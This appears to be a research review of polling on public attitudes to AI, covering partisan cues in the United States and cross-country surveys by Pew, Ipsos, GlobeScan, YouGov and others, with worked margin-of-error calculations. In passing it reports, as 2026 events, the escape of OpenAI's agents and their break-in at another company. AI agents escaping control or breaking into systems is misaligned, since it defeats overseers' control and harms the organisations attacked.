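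Those effects are modest, and the statements brought people's views closer together, whereas partisan cues usually push them apart. The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about AI, and the optimistic one had more effect on people who started out negative. The statements carried no party label, so readers had no reason to dismiss them as the other side's. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced willingness to sign a petition about AI by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain why politicians had not taken up AI as an issue. Politicians did take it up in 2026, so the result may describe an earlier period.

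Toscano and Stone did attach parties to positions on AI. They asked each person whether a candidate in their district would gain or lose their support by taking a particular stance. They randomly assigned the candidate's party and one of three stances: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Trump voters in the 17 most Republican states turned against Republican candidates who wanted to limit state regulation, while those in the most Democratic states favored such candidates. The report gives the sizes of these effects only in charts. The study tests whether voters punish candidates for their positions, rather than whether leaders shape voters' opinions, and it relies on people predicting their own votes.

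Two other results come closer to testing a party cue, though neither is from an experiment on AI opinion. In a 2025 poll (*Preemption polling toplines*), the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill to stop states regulating AI, and 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. The poll had no comparison group that answered without seeing Trump's name, so it can't show how much of that opposition his name produced. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A short message that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28% less persuasive. If the same holds for people who warn about AI, Republicans who came to see them as Democratic allies would give their warnings less weight.

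Outside AI, there is strong evidence that party leaders' cues shape opinion, and Trump's seem unusually powerful. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomized test by Politico and the polling firm Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra tax for a bill that Trump endorsed, and on some measures his backing had more than twice the effect of other Republican lawmakers'. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. Ma and Miles (2025) similarly found, in two experiments on an invented free trade agreement, that support fell when people learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

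| Study | What people saw | Party or leader named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Political statement on AI and jobs | No | Demand for intervention changed by −2.6 to +6.7 points |
| Toscano and Stone | A candidate's stance on AI rules | Yes | Trump voters in the most Republican states turned against Republicans who back preemption |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Claim that a chatbot is biased against one's party | Yes | Chatbot 28% less persuasive |
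| Particle.news, on the Politico test | Tax bill with Trump's endorsement | Yes | Supporters accept about $65 more a month |
| Ma and Miles | Parties' stances on a trade deal | Yes | Support fell after a hostile cue |

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could show people the same claim, that AI might escape human control, and randomly credit it to Sanders, to Bannon or to nobody. Another group would read Trump's dismissal. All of them would then answer YouGov's extinction question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect when about half of people are concerned, each group would need roughly

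2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

from each party. With four groups and two parties that is about 12,500 people, a little more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

### How much politics explains at present

Before the disputes of 2026, people's politics did little to predict how much AI worried them. In October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI, from deepfakes to autonomous weapons, on a scale from 0 to 4. Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI?* that a regression on age, sex, education, politics, income, religion and other traits explained only 8% of the variation in people's average scores. Being a woman and being spiritual each predicted slightly more concern, but none of the three measures of political leaning did.

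The regression included three measures of conservatism (general, economic and social), which overlap so much that it is hard to detect the effect of any one. If each pair had a correlation of 0.8, for instance, the uncertainty around each estimate would nearly double. Travis M. also checked each concern's correlation with politics separately, which avoids that problem. More conservative people were less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16). For the other 14 concerns, the study found no correlation with politics large enough to report.

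The study could still have missed a real difference. The gap between Harris and Trump voters in Politico's poll, about 0.27 standard deviations, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, which is below the study's 0.15 minimum for mention. The timing also matters, because Pew found the parties almost level on general concern in 2025.

In a 2025 University of Massachusetts poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict AI regulation. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that party also had no significant effect on support once the researchers controlled for ideology and demographic traits. Since most conservatives are Republicans, controlling for ideology removes much of what party would otherwise explain.

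Other researchers see the beginnings of a divide. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, summarizes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by their beliefs about AI's economic effects, such as whether it would replace or help workers, and found that the groups lined up with existing political preferences. They warn that politicians could easily exploit this. As with the Clearer Thinking results on inequality, the division is clearest where AI bears on long-standing disputes about money and work.

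### Why liberals moved and conservatives did not

Four explanations fit at least some of the evidence, and each has a different bearing on whether public worry is evidence about the risk itself. The general rule comes from probability theory. Someone who starts with a view of how likely a catastrophe is should revise it when worry rises by

odds afterward = odds before × P(worry rises if the risk is high) / P(worry rises if the risk is low).

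If worry would rise 80% of the time when the risk is high and 60% of the time when it is low, a person who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should raise it only to about 13% after seeing worry rise. If worry would rise only 20% of the time when the risk is low, the person should raise it to about 31%.

If people worry about AI because Sanders or Van Hollen does, they are not checking the danger for themselves, so their worry, however widespread, adds almost no evidence beyond the senator's own judgment. The same applies to Republicans who dismiss the danger because Trump does. Leader cues explain the rise in liberal worry fairly well from late 2025, when Democrats began to organize around data centers, but they explain the earlier rise badly. Pew had already recorded a rise in Democratic concern by 2025, and Battiston and colleagues found that AI hardly featured in party platforms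 or the parties' social media in the period they studied.

Distrust of a president who promotes AI fits the timing better, since Democratic concern began to climb after Trump's return to office. Trump's enthusiasm can be enough to put his opponents off AI, even without cues from Democratic leaders. The resulting worry may be reasonable, but it is evidence about safeguards more than about the technology. Distrust also does not explain conservatives' steady worry about extinction, since their own president was in charge.

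Liberals and conservatives may also have seen different news. Jacobson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that left-leaning outlets stressed the risks of facial recognition, while right-leaning ones stressed its security benefits and its abuse by foreign governments. If outlets split the same way on AI catastrophe, the value of liberal worry as evidence would depend on whether they chose stories for accuracy or to fit a political line. The largest story of 2026, the escape of OpenAI's agents, got wide coverage, so any difference in what liberals and conservatives saw would have to come mainly from how outlets presented it.

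The remaining possibility is that people learned something true about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers the most direct evidence that information can raise worry. After a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among people who had known least about the subject, as we would expect if they were learning. But the audience had chosen to attend, the study had no comparison group, and a one-sided argument would have produced much the same result. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried.

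Learning also doesn't easily explain why only liberals became more worried, unless something held conservatives back. Suppose events since 2023 would have raised concern by 19 points in both groups, but Trump's dismissals lowered it by 20 among conservatives. That would match YouGov's figures exactly. The same figures could result if events changed nobody's mind, conservatives ignored Trump, and liberals reacted against him. In the first case, the liberal rise is good evidence of danger, and conservatives would have responded similarly without Trump's dismissals. In the second, neither group's answers provide much information about AI. Only repeated interviews with the same people, or an experiment that varies the leader's name, could distinguish the two explanations.

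## Optimism and worry about AI around the world

Trump and Sanders may help explain why Americans disagree about AI, but not why Italians are as worried about it as Americans, or why South Koreans are much less worried. Comparing countries requires surveys that use the same question in each one. The largest surveys measure general concern about AI, not fear of catastrophe, so someone who worries about deepfakes counts the same as someone who worries about extinction.

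Most of these surveys find more optimism in China, India, Nigeria and much of Southeast Asia than in North America and much of Europe. But a country's results can vary widely between surveys, depending on the question and how the pollster recruited respondents.

### Concern in 25 countries

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey has the most careful sampling of the group. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and another of 5,023 Americans that June. Interviewers phoned people in 13 countries, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and all ten European countries surveyed. In another ten, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, they interviewed people in person, which let them include adults without internet access. Australians and Americans answered through probability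 panels. With about 1,200 people in a typical country, a difference of less than about 5 points between two countries could be chance.

Pew used its long-running US question about whether people are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally.

The United States and Italy had the largest shares of people mainly concerned about AI, at 50% each, followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%), Greece (47%) and Canada (45%). Half of these six countries are English-speaking. The lowest shares were in South Korea (16%), India (19%), Israel (21%) and Nigeria (24%). Within Europe, the share ranged from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy.

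Enthusiasm varied much less than concern. The share of people who were mainly excited was 16% in India and 17% in Germany, and it was between 9% and 22% everywhere except Israel, where it was 29%. Mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea. In Pew's data, the less worried countries mostly have more people with mixed feelings or no answer, rather than more enthusiasts.

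Nonresponse matters most in India, where 26% of the sample gave no answer, compared with 1% in the United States. Excluding these people raises the mainly concerned share in India from 19% to 26%. That is still about half the American figure, so nonresponse doesn't explain the difference.

### How many people had heard of AI

Many of those surveyed knew little about AI. Pew Research Center reported that 53% of Japanese adults and 47% of Americans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 18% in Indonesia, 17% in Nigeria, 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. In Kenya 49% had heard nothing at all, as had 43% in Indonesia and 35% in India, where another 19% did not answer. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per capita and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI.

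Before asking how people felt about AI, Pew's interviewers explained that it "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. Most people who had never heard of AI still gave an opinion. In Indonesia, 43% of adults had heard nothing about AI before the interview, but only 5% did not say how it made them feel, so at least 38% gave an opinion on something they had just learned about. Rethink Priorities worried about such "pseudo-opinions" in American polls about extinction, and they must be far more common in Indonesia or Kenya.

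Awareness of AI does not predict concern very well. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between the share of people who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned about it is about 0.36, which could be due to chance with so few countries. Japan had the highest awareness but below-average concern. Brazil had low awareness, with 22% having heard a lot, but was nearly as concerned as the United States.

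Differences within countries are more consistent. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those 50 and older. People who use the internet almost constantly were also more likely than others to be excited. Most other multinational surveys about AI recruit people online, where these users are easiest to reach, so their respondents may be more enthusiastic than the general public.

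### Excitement and nervousness together

The market research company Ipsos runs one of these online surveys, the AI Monitor, every year. The fifth edition, in 2026, covered 32 countries. It asked people whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. On average, half were nervous, and about as many were excited. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes people in Asia and Latin America as more likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks, and people in Europe and North America as more nervous.

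Britain was far from the international average in Ipsos' *The British reserve*, with 62% of people nervous about AI and 29% excited. New Zealanders were also wary. Ipsos found that only 35% thought AI's potential benefits to society outweighed its environmental costs, compared with 49% across all the countries surveyed, and only 20% expected AI to improve the economy.

Because excitement and nervousness are separate questions, both can be high in the same country. If E percent of people are excited and N percent are nervous, then the share who feel both is at least

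E + N − 100.

According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52% of people across 30 countries were excited about AI in 2025 and 53% were nervous about it. At least 5% must have felt both, and Ipsos reported in 2026 that the same people often did.

On Pew's question about AI, 61% of South Koreans, 55% of Japanese and 53% of Germans chose the middle answer, equally concerned and excited. Someone both thrilled and frightened by AI would choose it, and so would someone with no strong feelings about it. Two countries with the same Pew results could therefore have very different levels of worry.

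### Whether attitudes are changing

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares the Ipsos surveys from 2022 to 2025. The 2025 survey reached 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March 21 to April 4. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who were nervous rose by 2 points to 52%.

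Several wary European countries became more positive about AI between 2022 and 2025. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. It also rose by 9 points in China, where opinion was already more favorable. The European increases narrowed the gap with Asia and Latin America but didn't close it.

In China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of people expected AI to profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. People in the four Southeast Asian countries were also more excited than nervous about AI. China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement of any country, and less than half of people in each were nervous.

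Nervousness rose fastest in India, where the share of people who were nervous increased by 14 points in a single year and the share who were excited increased by 2. If Ipsos interviewed about 770 people in each country, the average for the 2025 survey, the margin of error on such a change is about 5 points, so chance does not explain the rise in nervousness. India was still among the most optimistic countries in another company's poll the following year, so the rise doesn't mean that Indians turned against AI.

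The national changes in India and Germany are better evidence of trends than the global averages, because the list of countries surveyed changes. Ipsos gives an average of 53% nervous about AI for 2025, Stanford HAI gives 52%, and the 2026 average was 50%. The one-point difference for 2025 could be because Stanford HAI included Chinese data that may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. The 2026 survey covered two more countries than the 2025 one. Ipsos thinks attitudes have changed little since a jump between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared.

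Optimism also depends on whether people are thinking of their own lives or the economy. In the 2025 survey, 56% of respondents expected AI to reduce the time it takes them to get things done, compared with 78% in China. Only 40% expected it to make their job better, compared with 33% of Americans.

Another Ipsos survey found wider differences over whether AI will create or destroy jobs. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries for Google between September 22 and October 10, 2025. According to figures that Stanford HAI credits to Ipsos and Google, more than 60% in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States and Canada, 67% and 68% expected it to eliminate jobs. Google paid for the survey and sells AI products, but this does not obviously explain the differences between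 countries.

### Whether AI will make society better

The London polling firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* ranks the countries by the balance of positive and negative answers. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany.

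Public First has asked Americans the same question since 2024. Dahlkamp (2026) gives the results in *People around the world see a winner on AI*.

| Year | AI will make society better | AI will make society worse | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39% | 34% | +5 |
| 2025 | 40% | 36% | +4 |
| 2026 | 31% | 40% | −9 |

The 13-point fall in the balance is probably real. Each poll surveyed about 1,200 Americans, which gives a margin of error on the fall of about 7 points, or about 9 after weighting. The break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents can't have caused the fall, because Politico published the results on June 15, weeks before it happened.

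Americans were more hopeful about their own lives than about society. The balance on whether AI would make things better for them personally fell from +15 points in 2024 to +5 in 2026, and the balance for the next generation fell from +10 to −4. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, the balance for society fell from +4 to −13 in one year. Unlike young adults in most of the countries Pew surveyed, this group was not enthusiastic about AI.

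Dahlkamp reports a similar shift among young people in Britain. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that their net positivity fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. This must come from a different question, perhaps about how people feel toward AI, since +46 is far above the −13 among young Americans on whether AI will help society. A country's apparent optimism can differ by dozens of points between two questions in the same poll.

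Just over a third of respondents to Public First's survey ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries. This seems to conflict with the American salience polls, in which AI ranks low, but Public First asked about the next five years, and people may expect AI to matter more in the future than it does to their votes now.

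### Trust in AI and in those who control it

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest of these surveys, with 48,340 people in 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% used AI intentionally and regularly for personal reasons, work or study, but about half did not feel they understood it. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reported that 83% believed AI would bring a wide range of benefits (*Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*, 2025).

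More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used AI regularly at work, and their trust in it was similarly high, according to Stanford HAI. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it. The researchers define trust partly by whether people rely on AI's output when making decisions and are comfortable giving it the information it needs.

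The survey was online, which affects the comparison between rich and poor countries. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian sample was more urban and more educated than the Nigerian population. Gillespie and colleagues found that emerging economies remained more trusting and positive after they controlled for age and education. But controlling for education cannot correct for differences between Nigerian graduates who join online panels and those who don't. In Stanford HAI's data on whole populations, AI use rises with GDP per capita, the reverse of the pattern among employees in the survey. The figure of over 80% in Nigeria is therefore better read as describing connected office workers, and the trust reported there probably should be too.

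A United Nations Development Programme survey found a similar pattern. The Star's *Study* (2025) reports that 83% of people in China trusted AI, and that trust was also high in Egypt, Kyrgyzstan, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Trust was lower in the United States, Germany, Australia and Greece. Japan was an exception among rich countries, with 65% trusting AI.

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies even more than trust in AI. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Unusually, more Nigerians trusted the United States (79%) and China (79%) than trusted their own country (46%).

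Stanford HAI reports that in another survey, the United States had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI of any country, at 31% against an average of 54%. In Pew's survey, trust was lower in Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan than in the United States. The difference in ranking could come from the choice of countries or from the wording, since one question was about regulating AI "responsibly" and the other about regulating it "effectively". In both surveys, Americans' trust was well below average.

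### Young adults on the dangers of AI

GlobeScan, a research consultancy, asked about the risks of AI more than people's general mood toward it. In July and August 2025, it surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets, asking how serious they considered each of a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share of Generation Z, the youngest adults, who called the dangers "very serious".

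The share of young people who called the dangers of AI very serious was highest in the United States and India, at 40%, followed by Indonesia and South Africa at 39%. It was lowest in Japan and Thailand, at 12%, followed by China and Italy at 13%. These differences do not follow income or region. Within Southeast Asia, the share ranged from 12% in Thailand and 19% in Vietnam to 30% in Singapore and 39% in Indonesia.

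The samples of young people are small. GlobeScan surveyed about 970 people in each market, and if a fifth of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error on the 27-point difference between Indonesia and Japan would be about 8 points before weighting. That difference is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, but the order of countries in the middle of the list is unreliable. The gap between Mexico (33%) and Canada (27%), for example, could easily be due to sampling error.

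### The same countries in different surveys

The table compares 13 countries. The Pew columns describe all adults in 2025, and the GlobeScan column describes only Generation Z. The last column ranks each country among the 15 that Public First surveyed in 2026, from most positive to most negative about AI's effect on society. A dash means the pollster did not cover the country.

| Country | Heard a lot about AI (Pew) | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More excited than concerned (Pew) | Dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) | View of AI's effect on society (Public First) |
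|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 10% | 40% | bottom five |
| Canada | 41% | 45% | 9% | 27% | bottom five |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 39% | 13% | 30% | bottom five |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 17% | 24% | bottom five |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 12% | 13% | – |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 16% | 12% | middle |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 22% | 21% | – |
| China | – | – | – | 13% | – |
| Indonesia | 18% | 32% | 14% | 39% | middle |
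| India | 14% | 19% | 16% | 40% | top four |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 20% | 28% | top four |
| South Africa | 30% | 30% | 18% | 39% | middle |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 10% | 23% | top four |

The United States is the most consistent country in the table, near the worried end of every survey that covers it. But across the 22 countries that both Pew and GlobeScan surveyed, the correlation between Pew's share of people mainly concerned about AI and GlobeScan's share of young adults who call its dangers very serious is almost exactly zero. Italy is tied for the highest share in Pew's survey but is near the bottom in GlobeScan's, while India is near the bottom in Pew's and tied for the highest in GlobeScan's.

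Some of this difference comes from comparing all adults with young ones, since older people are usually warier. But age cannot explain India, where it was the young who expressed alarm. Indians also show that hope and worry can coexist. They are among the most positive people in Public First's survey and use AI at work more than most. Yet their nervousness rose faster than anyone else's in 2025, and their young adults are as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious.

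Japan is an exception for a different reason. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares agreement with eight statements about AI in more than 30 countries, and Japan is consistently among the lowest. The Japanese would therefore look gloomy in a ranking by excitement and calm in a ranking by nervousness. They look more ordinary on questions that don't ask for agreement. Pew found them slightly less concerned than the median country, and most Japanese in the Google survey expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Their low agreement is the reverse of acquiescence, and probably reflects how people in Japan respond to agree-or-disagree questions more than what they think of AI.

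Polls conflict on Latin America. Ipsos groups the region with Asia as more positive about AI, and Public First puts Brazil among the most optimistic countries it surveyed. But in Pew's face-to-face interviews, Brazilians were nearly as concerned as Americans, and mainly concerned people outnumbered mainly excited ones by almost five to one. More people were also mainly concerned than mainly excited in Argentina (39% to 13%) and Mexico (35% to 13%).

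The surveys also conflict on Indonesia, though less sharply. Ipsos found Indonesians among the most excited in the world, while Pew found twice as many mainly concerned as mainly excited. Pew's interviewers, unlike Ipsos's online survey, could reach Indonesians who had never heard of AI. The best-supported contrast is therefore between North America and a few countries, such as India, Nigeria and South Korea. Fewer people in those countries than in North America were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, and most people there expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates in the Google survey. On GlobeScan's question about dangers, however, young Indians were as worried as young Americans.

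### Why a nervous country need not fear catastrophe

GlobeScan's phrase "the dangers of artificial intelligence" could make people think of job losses, scams or weapons as easily as extinction. GlobeScan interprets the answers mainly as worry about jobs and economic opportunity. Public First's results are more relevant to catastrophe, since loss of human control was among its respondents' most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Zhang and Johnson do not report how many people in each country named loss of control, so the results don't show whether Americans fear it more than Nigerians do.

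In the United States, general attitudes toward AI are a poor guide to fear of catastrophe because the two do not rise and fall together. Conservatives have become less concerned about AI in daily life since 2023 but remain about as concerned that it could end humanity. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were much more likely than nonusers to be concerned about extinction, even though heavy internet users in the countries Pew surveyed are generally the most excited about AI. If the same is true elsewhere, fear of catastrophe could be more common in a country with many enthusiastic users, such as India, than in one that is merely wary of AI.

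## Whether fear of AI catastrophe is an English-speaking phenomenon

The idea that English-speaking countries fear AI most rests largely on polls about general attitudes to AI. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed four English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five Western European ones (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). People in the English-speaking countries tended to be more negative about AI's effects across 17 areas, from healthcare to dating, but the nine countries' answers were much more similar when YouGov asked about human extinction.

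### General mood in nine Western countries

Spaniards were the most positive about AI, with 37% positive and 21% negative. Among Americans and Britons, 25% were positive and 38–39% negative. The countries differed more when YouGov asked whether AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks. The table shows those answers alongside answers to a later YouGov question on AI's effect on society, which English, Posthofen and colleagues report in a paper covering 12 countries. The balance is the share expecting more benefits minus the share expecting more drawbacks, and the last column is a similar net score.

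| Country | More benefits | More drawbacks | Balance | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 36% | −11 | −23 |
| Australia | 25% | 33% | −8 | −10 |
| Britain | 28% | 31% | −3 | −23 |
| Canada | 28% | 31% | −3 | −2 |
| France | 31% | 27% | +4 | −13 |
| Germany | 35% | 24% | +11 | −5 |
| Italy | 36% | 22% | +14 | +3 |
| Denmark | 42% | 14% | +28 | – |
| Spain | 49% | 18% | +31 | +20 |

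On the balance of benefits and drawbacks, every English-speaking country scores lower than every Western European one. But Britain and Canada are only 7 points below France, and if YouGov interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, the margin of error on that difference is also about 7 points, before weighting. France and Spain are 27 points apart, slightly more than the 24 points between the English-speaking and Western European averages.

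Countries did not group by language on the question about society, where the French were more negative than Australians or Canadians. English and colleagues also asked about economic growth. France had the lowest score of all (−14), and Canada (+7) was slightly more hopeful than Germany or Italy (both +5).

English-speaking countries stand out most on work and culture. Two-thirds of Britons and Australians expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Britain's net score for AI's effect on job security was −56, compared with +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. The net score for creative culture was −25 in Britain, +17 in Italy and +30 in Spain. Among adults under 30, 40–49% in the English-speaking countries worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23–38% in Western Europe. These worries are enough to put a country near the bottom of a ranking by mood toward AI, regardless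 of what its people think about extinction.

### Why the polls disagree about Italy

Pew's 2025 survey found that concern about AI was also high outside English-speaking countries. Italy tied with the United States for the highest share of people more concerned than excited about AI, and Brazil and Greece were close behind. But in a YouGov poll taken months later, Italians were among the more optimistic.

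Pew asked how people feel about AI, while YouGov asked about its benefits. Someone can worry about AI and still think it will do more good than harm, so Pew's results should be more negative. To show how much more, the next table leaves out people who chose a middle answer or gave none, and gives the share of the rest who answered negatively.

| Country | Pew: mainly concerned | YouGov: more drawbacks | Difference |
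|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83% | 59% | 24 |
| Canada | 83% | 53% | 30 |
| Britain | 75% | 53% | 22 |
| Germany | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Italy | 81% | 38% | 43 |

Pew's question gets more negative answers in all five countries, usually by 22 to 30 points. The difference in Italy is 43 points, so the wording probably explains a little over half of the conflict.

Sampling may explain some of the rest, but not all of it. Pew phoned Italians, while YouGov used its online panel, which older people and those who seldom go online are less likely to join. Even if the panel could not reach a fifth of Italian adults, and all of them were mainly concerned, 71% of the other Italians who took a side in Pew's survey would still have been concerned, compared with the roughly 62% predicted from the pattern in the other four countries. Pew also phoned Germans, yet the two pollsters' results differ no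 more in Germany than in Britain. Translation may also contribute, since the Italian phrase for "more concerned than excited" may be easier to agree with than the English or German one.

Other results for Italy are closer to YouGov's. In GlobeScan's survey, young Italians were among the least likely to call the dangers of AI very serious, so Italy is weak evidence that AI worries continental Europeans as much as Americans. Greece and Brazil are still evidence that the worry is not confined to English-speaking countries, although Public First found Brazilians optimistic about AI's effect on society.

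### Geography and ideology

A survey by the polling company Mandate supports YouGov's grouping. It covered nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental European countries. According to the online magazine Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans.

Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. If the share was about the same in the other two countries, roughly six in ten continental Europeans who took a side thought AI's effects were negative. Continental Europeans seem less decided than Americans and Britons, but not much more enthusiastic.

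Social Europe's article argues that geography matters more than ideology. Up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while positive and neutral answers dominated among similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. This suggests that hostility to AI isn't a standard left-wing position everywhere. But the article compares progressives across countries and doesn't give the gap between progressives and conservatives within each one. That gap can be large in the United States, where liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart on YouGov's extinction question in September 2026, slightly more than the 15 points between Americans and continental Europeans in Mandate's survey. The article also urges European progressives not to import an "Anglo-American culture war", which gives its author a reason to stress geography.

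It offers three explanations for the divide. Europe isn't leading the race to build advanced AI, job losses attributed to AI have not begun there, and few Europeans have had to argue about a data center nearby. About 63% of Americans said a data center next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in the European countries. All three explanations concern harms that people can see around them and have little to do with extinction.

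The article also argues that skepticism explains why people in the two English-speaking countries use AI least. Weekly chatbot use was 37% in Britain and 47% in the United States, compared with 65% in Spain. YouGov's figures for personal use fit that account only for Britain. English and colleagues put weekly use at 37% in the United States, 35% in Italy and about a quarter in France. Americans were more negative about AI than the French but used it more.

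### Recent movement in Britain and Australia

Opinion of AI has become more negative in both countries since 2023, and faster in Australia. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. The share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 45% to 34%. The change was similar across ages, incomes and levels of education.

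Lowy's 64% is higher than the 33% of Australians who told YouGov they expected more drawbacks than benefits, mainly because the two polls offered different answers. Lowy asked people to choose between two statements, and only 2% chose neither, while 42% of YouGov's Australian respondents didn't take a side. Of those who did, 57% expected more drawbacks, which is between Lowy's results for 2024 and 2026.

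In Britain the change was smaller. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) describes a "growing UK pushback". According to a Greek news site's account of the findings, To Thema's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the share of British adults who saw more risk than benefit in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefit fell from 38% to 34%. If each survey had about 1,000 people, either 4-point change could be due to chance, although both point the same way. People who limited their use of AI mainly cited privacy and security. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise in worry.

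Western Europe may not be following the English-speaking countries. In the Ipsos surveys from 2022 to 2025, opinion of AI improved at least twice as much in Germany and France as in Britain. Those surveys ended before the events of 2026, which may have changed opinion on the continent too.

### Extinction compared with other dangers

In its nine-country poll, YouGov also let people choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% in each country chose robots or AI, compared with 53–65% who chose nuclear war. English and colleagues give the averages as 61% for nuclear war, 40% for climate change, 30% for a pandemic and 13% for AI, which was one percentage point below bees dying out.

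YouGov's article gives only the range for AI, 9% to 16%, so it doesn't show whether the English-speaking countries were at the top. Even if they were, their lead would be modest. If worry follows a bell curve in each country, the two ends of the range are about 0.35 standard deviations apart. The same calculation puts Americans and Danes about 0.7 apart on AI's benefits and drawbacks, so the countries differed at most half as much over extinction as over AI in general.

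The list may also understate American worry. In YouGov's US tables, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, all below the nine-country averages. Americans may have picked fewer causes each, which would lower their figure for AI too.

English and colleagues conclude that the public is unlikely to see AI as an existential threat. They infer too much from a question that gave respondents only three choices from a list that also included war, climate change and disease. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, yet in August no more than 16% had put it among their three choices.

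British data on the list question also go back further than most. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% of Britons chose AI in 2016 and 17% in 2023, with most of the increase coming in a little over a year, after ChatGPT appeared. The British share had stopped rising by August 2025, when no country was above 16%, even though Britons had grown more doubtful about AI in general.

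A list can also prompt people to think of AI. To avoid this, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9% named AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. The most common answers were climate change (58%) and nuclear weapons (42%). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but not name it because they worry about looking silly.

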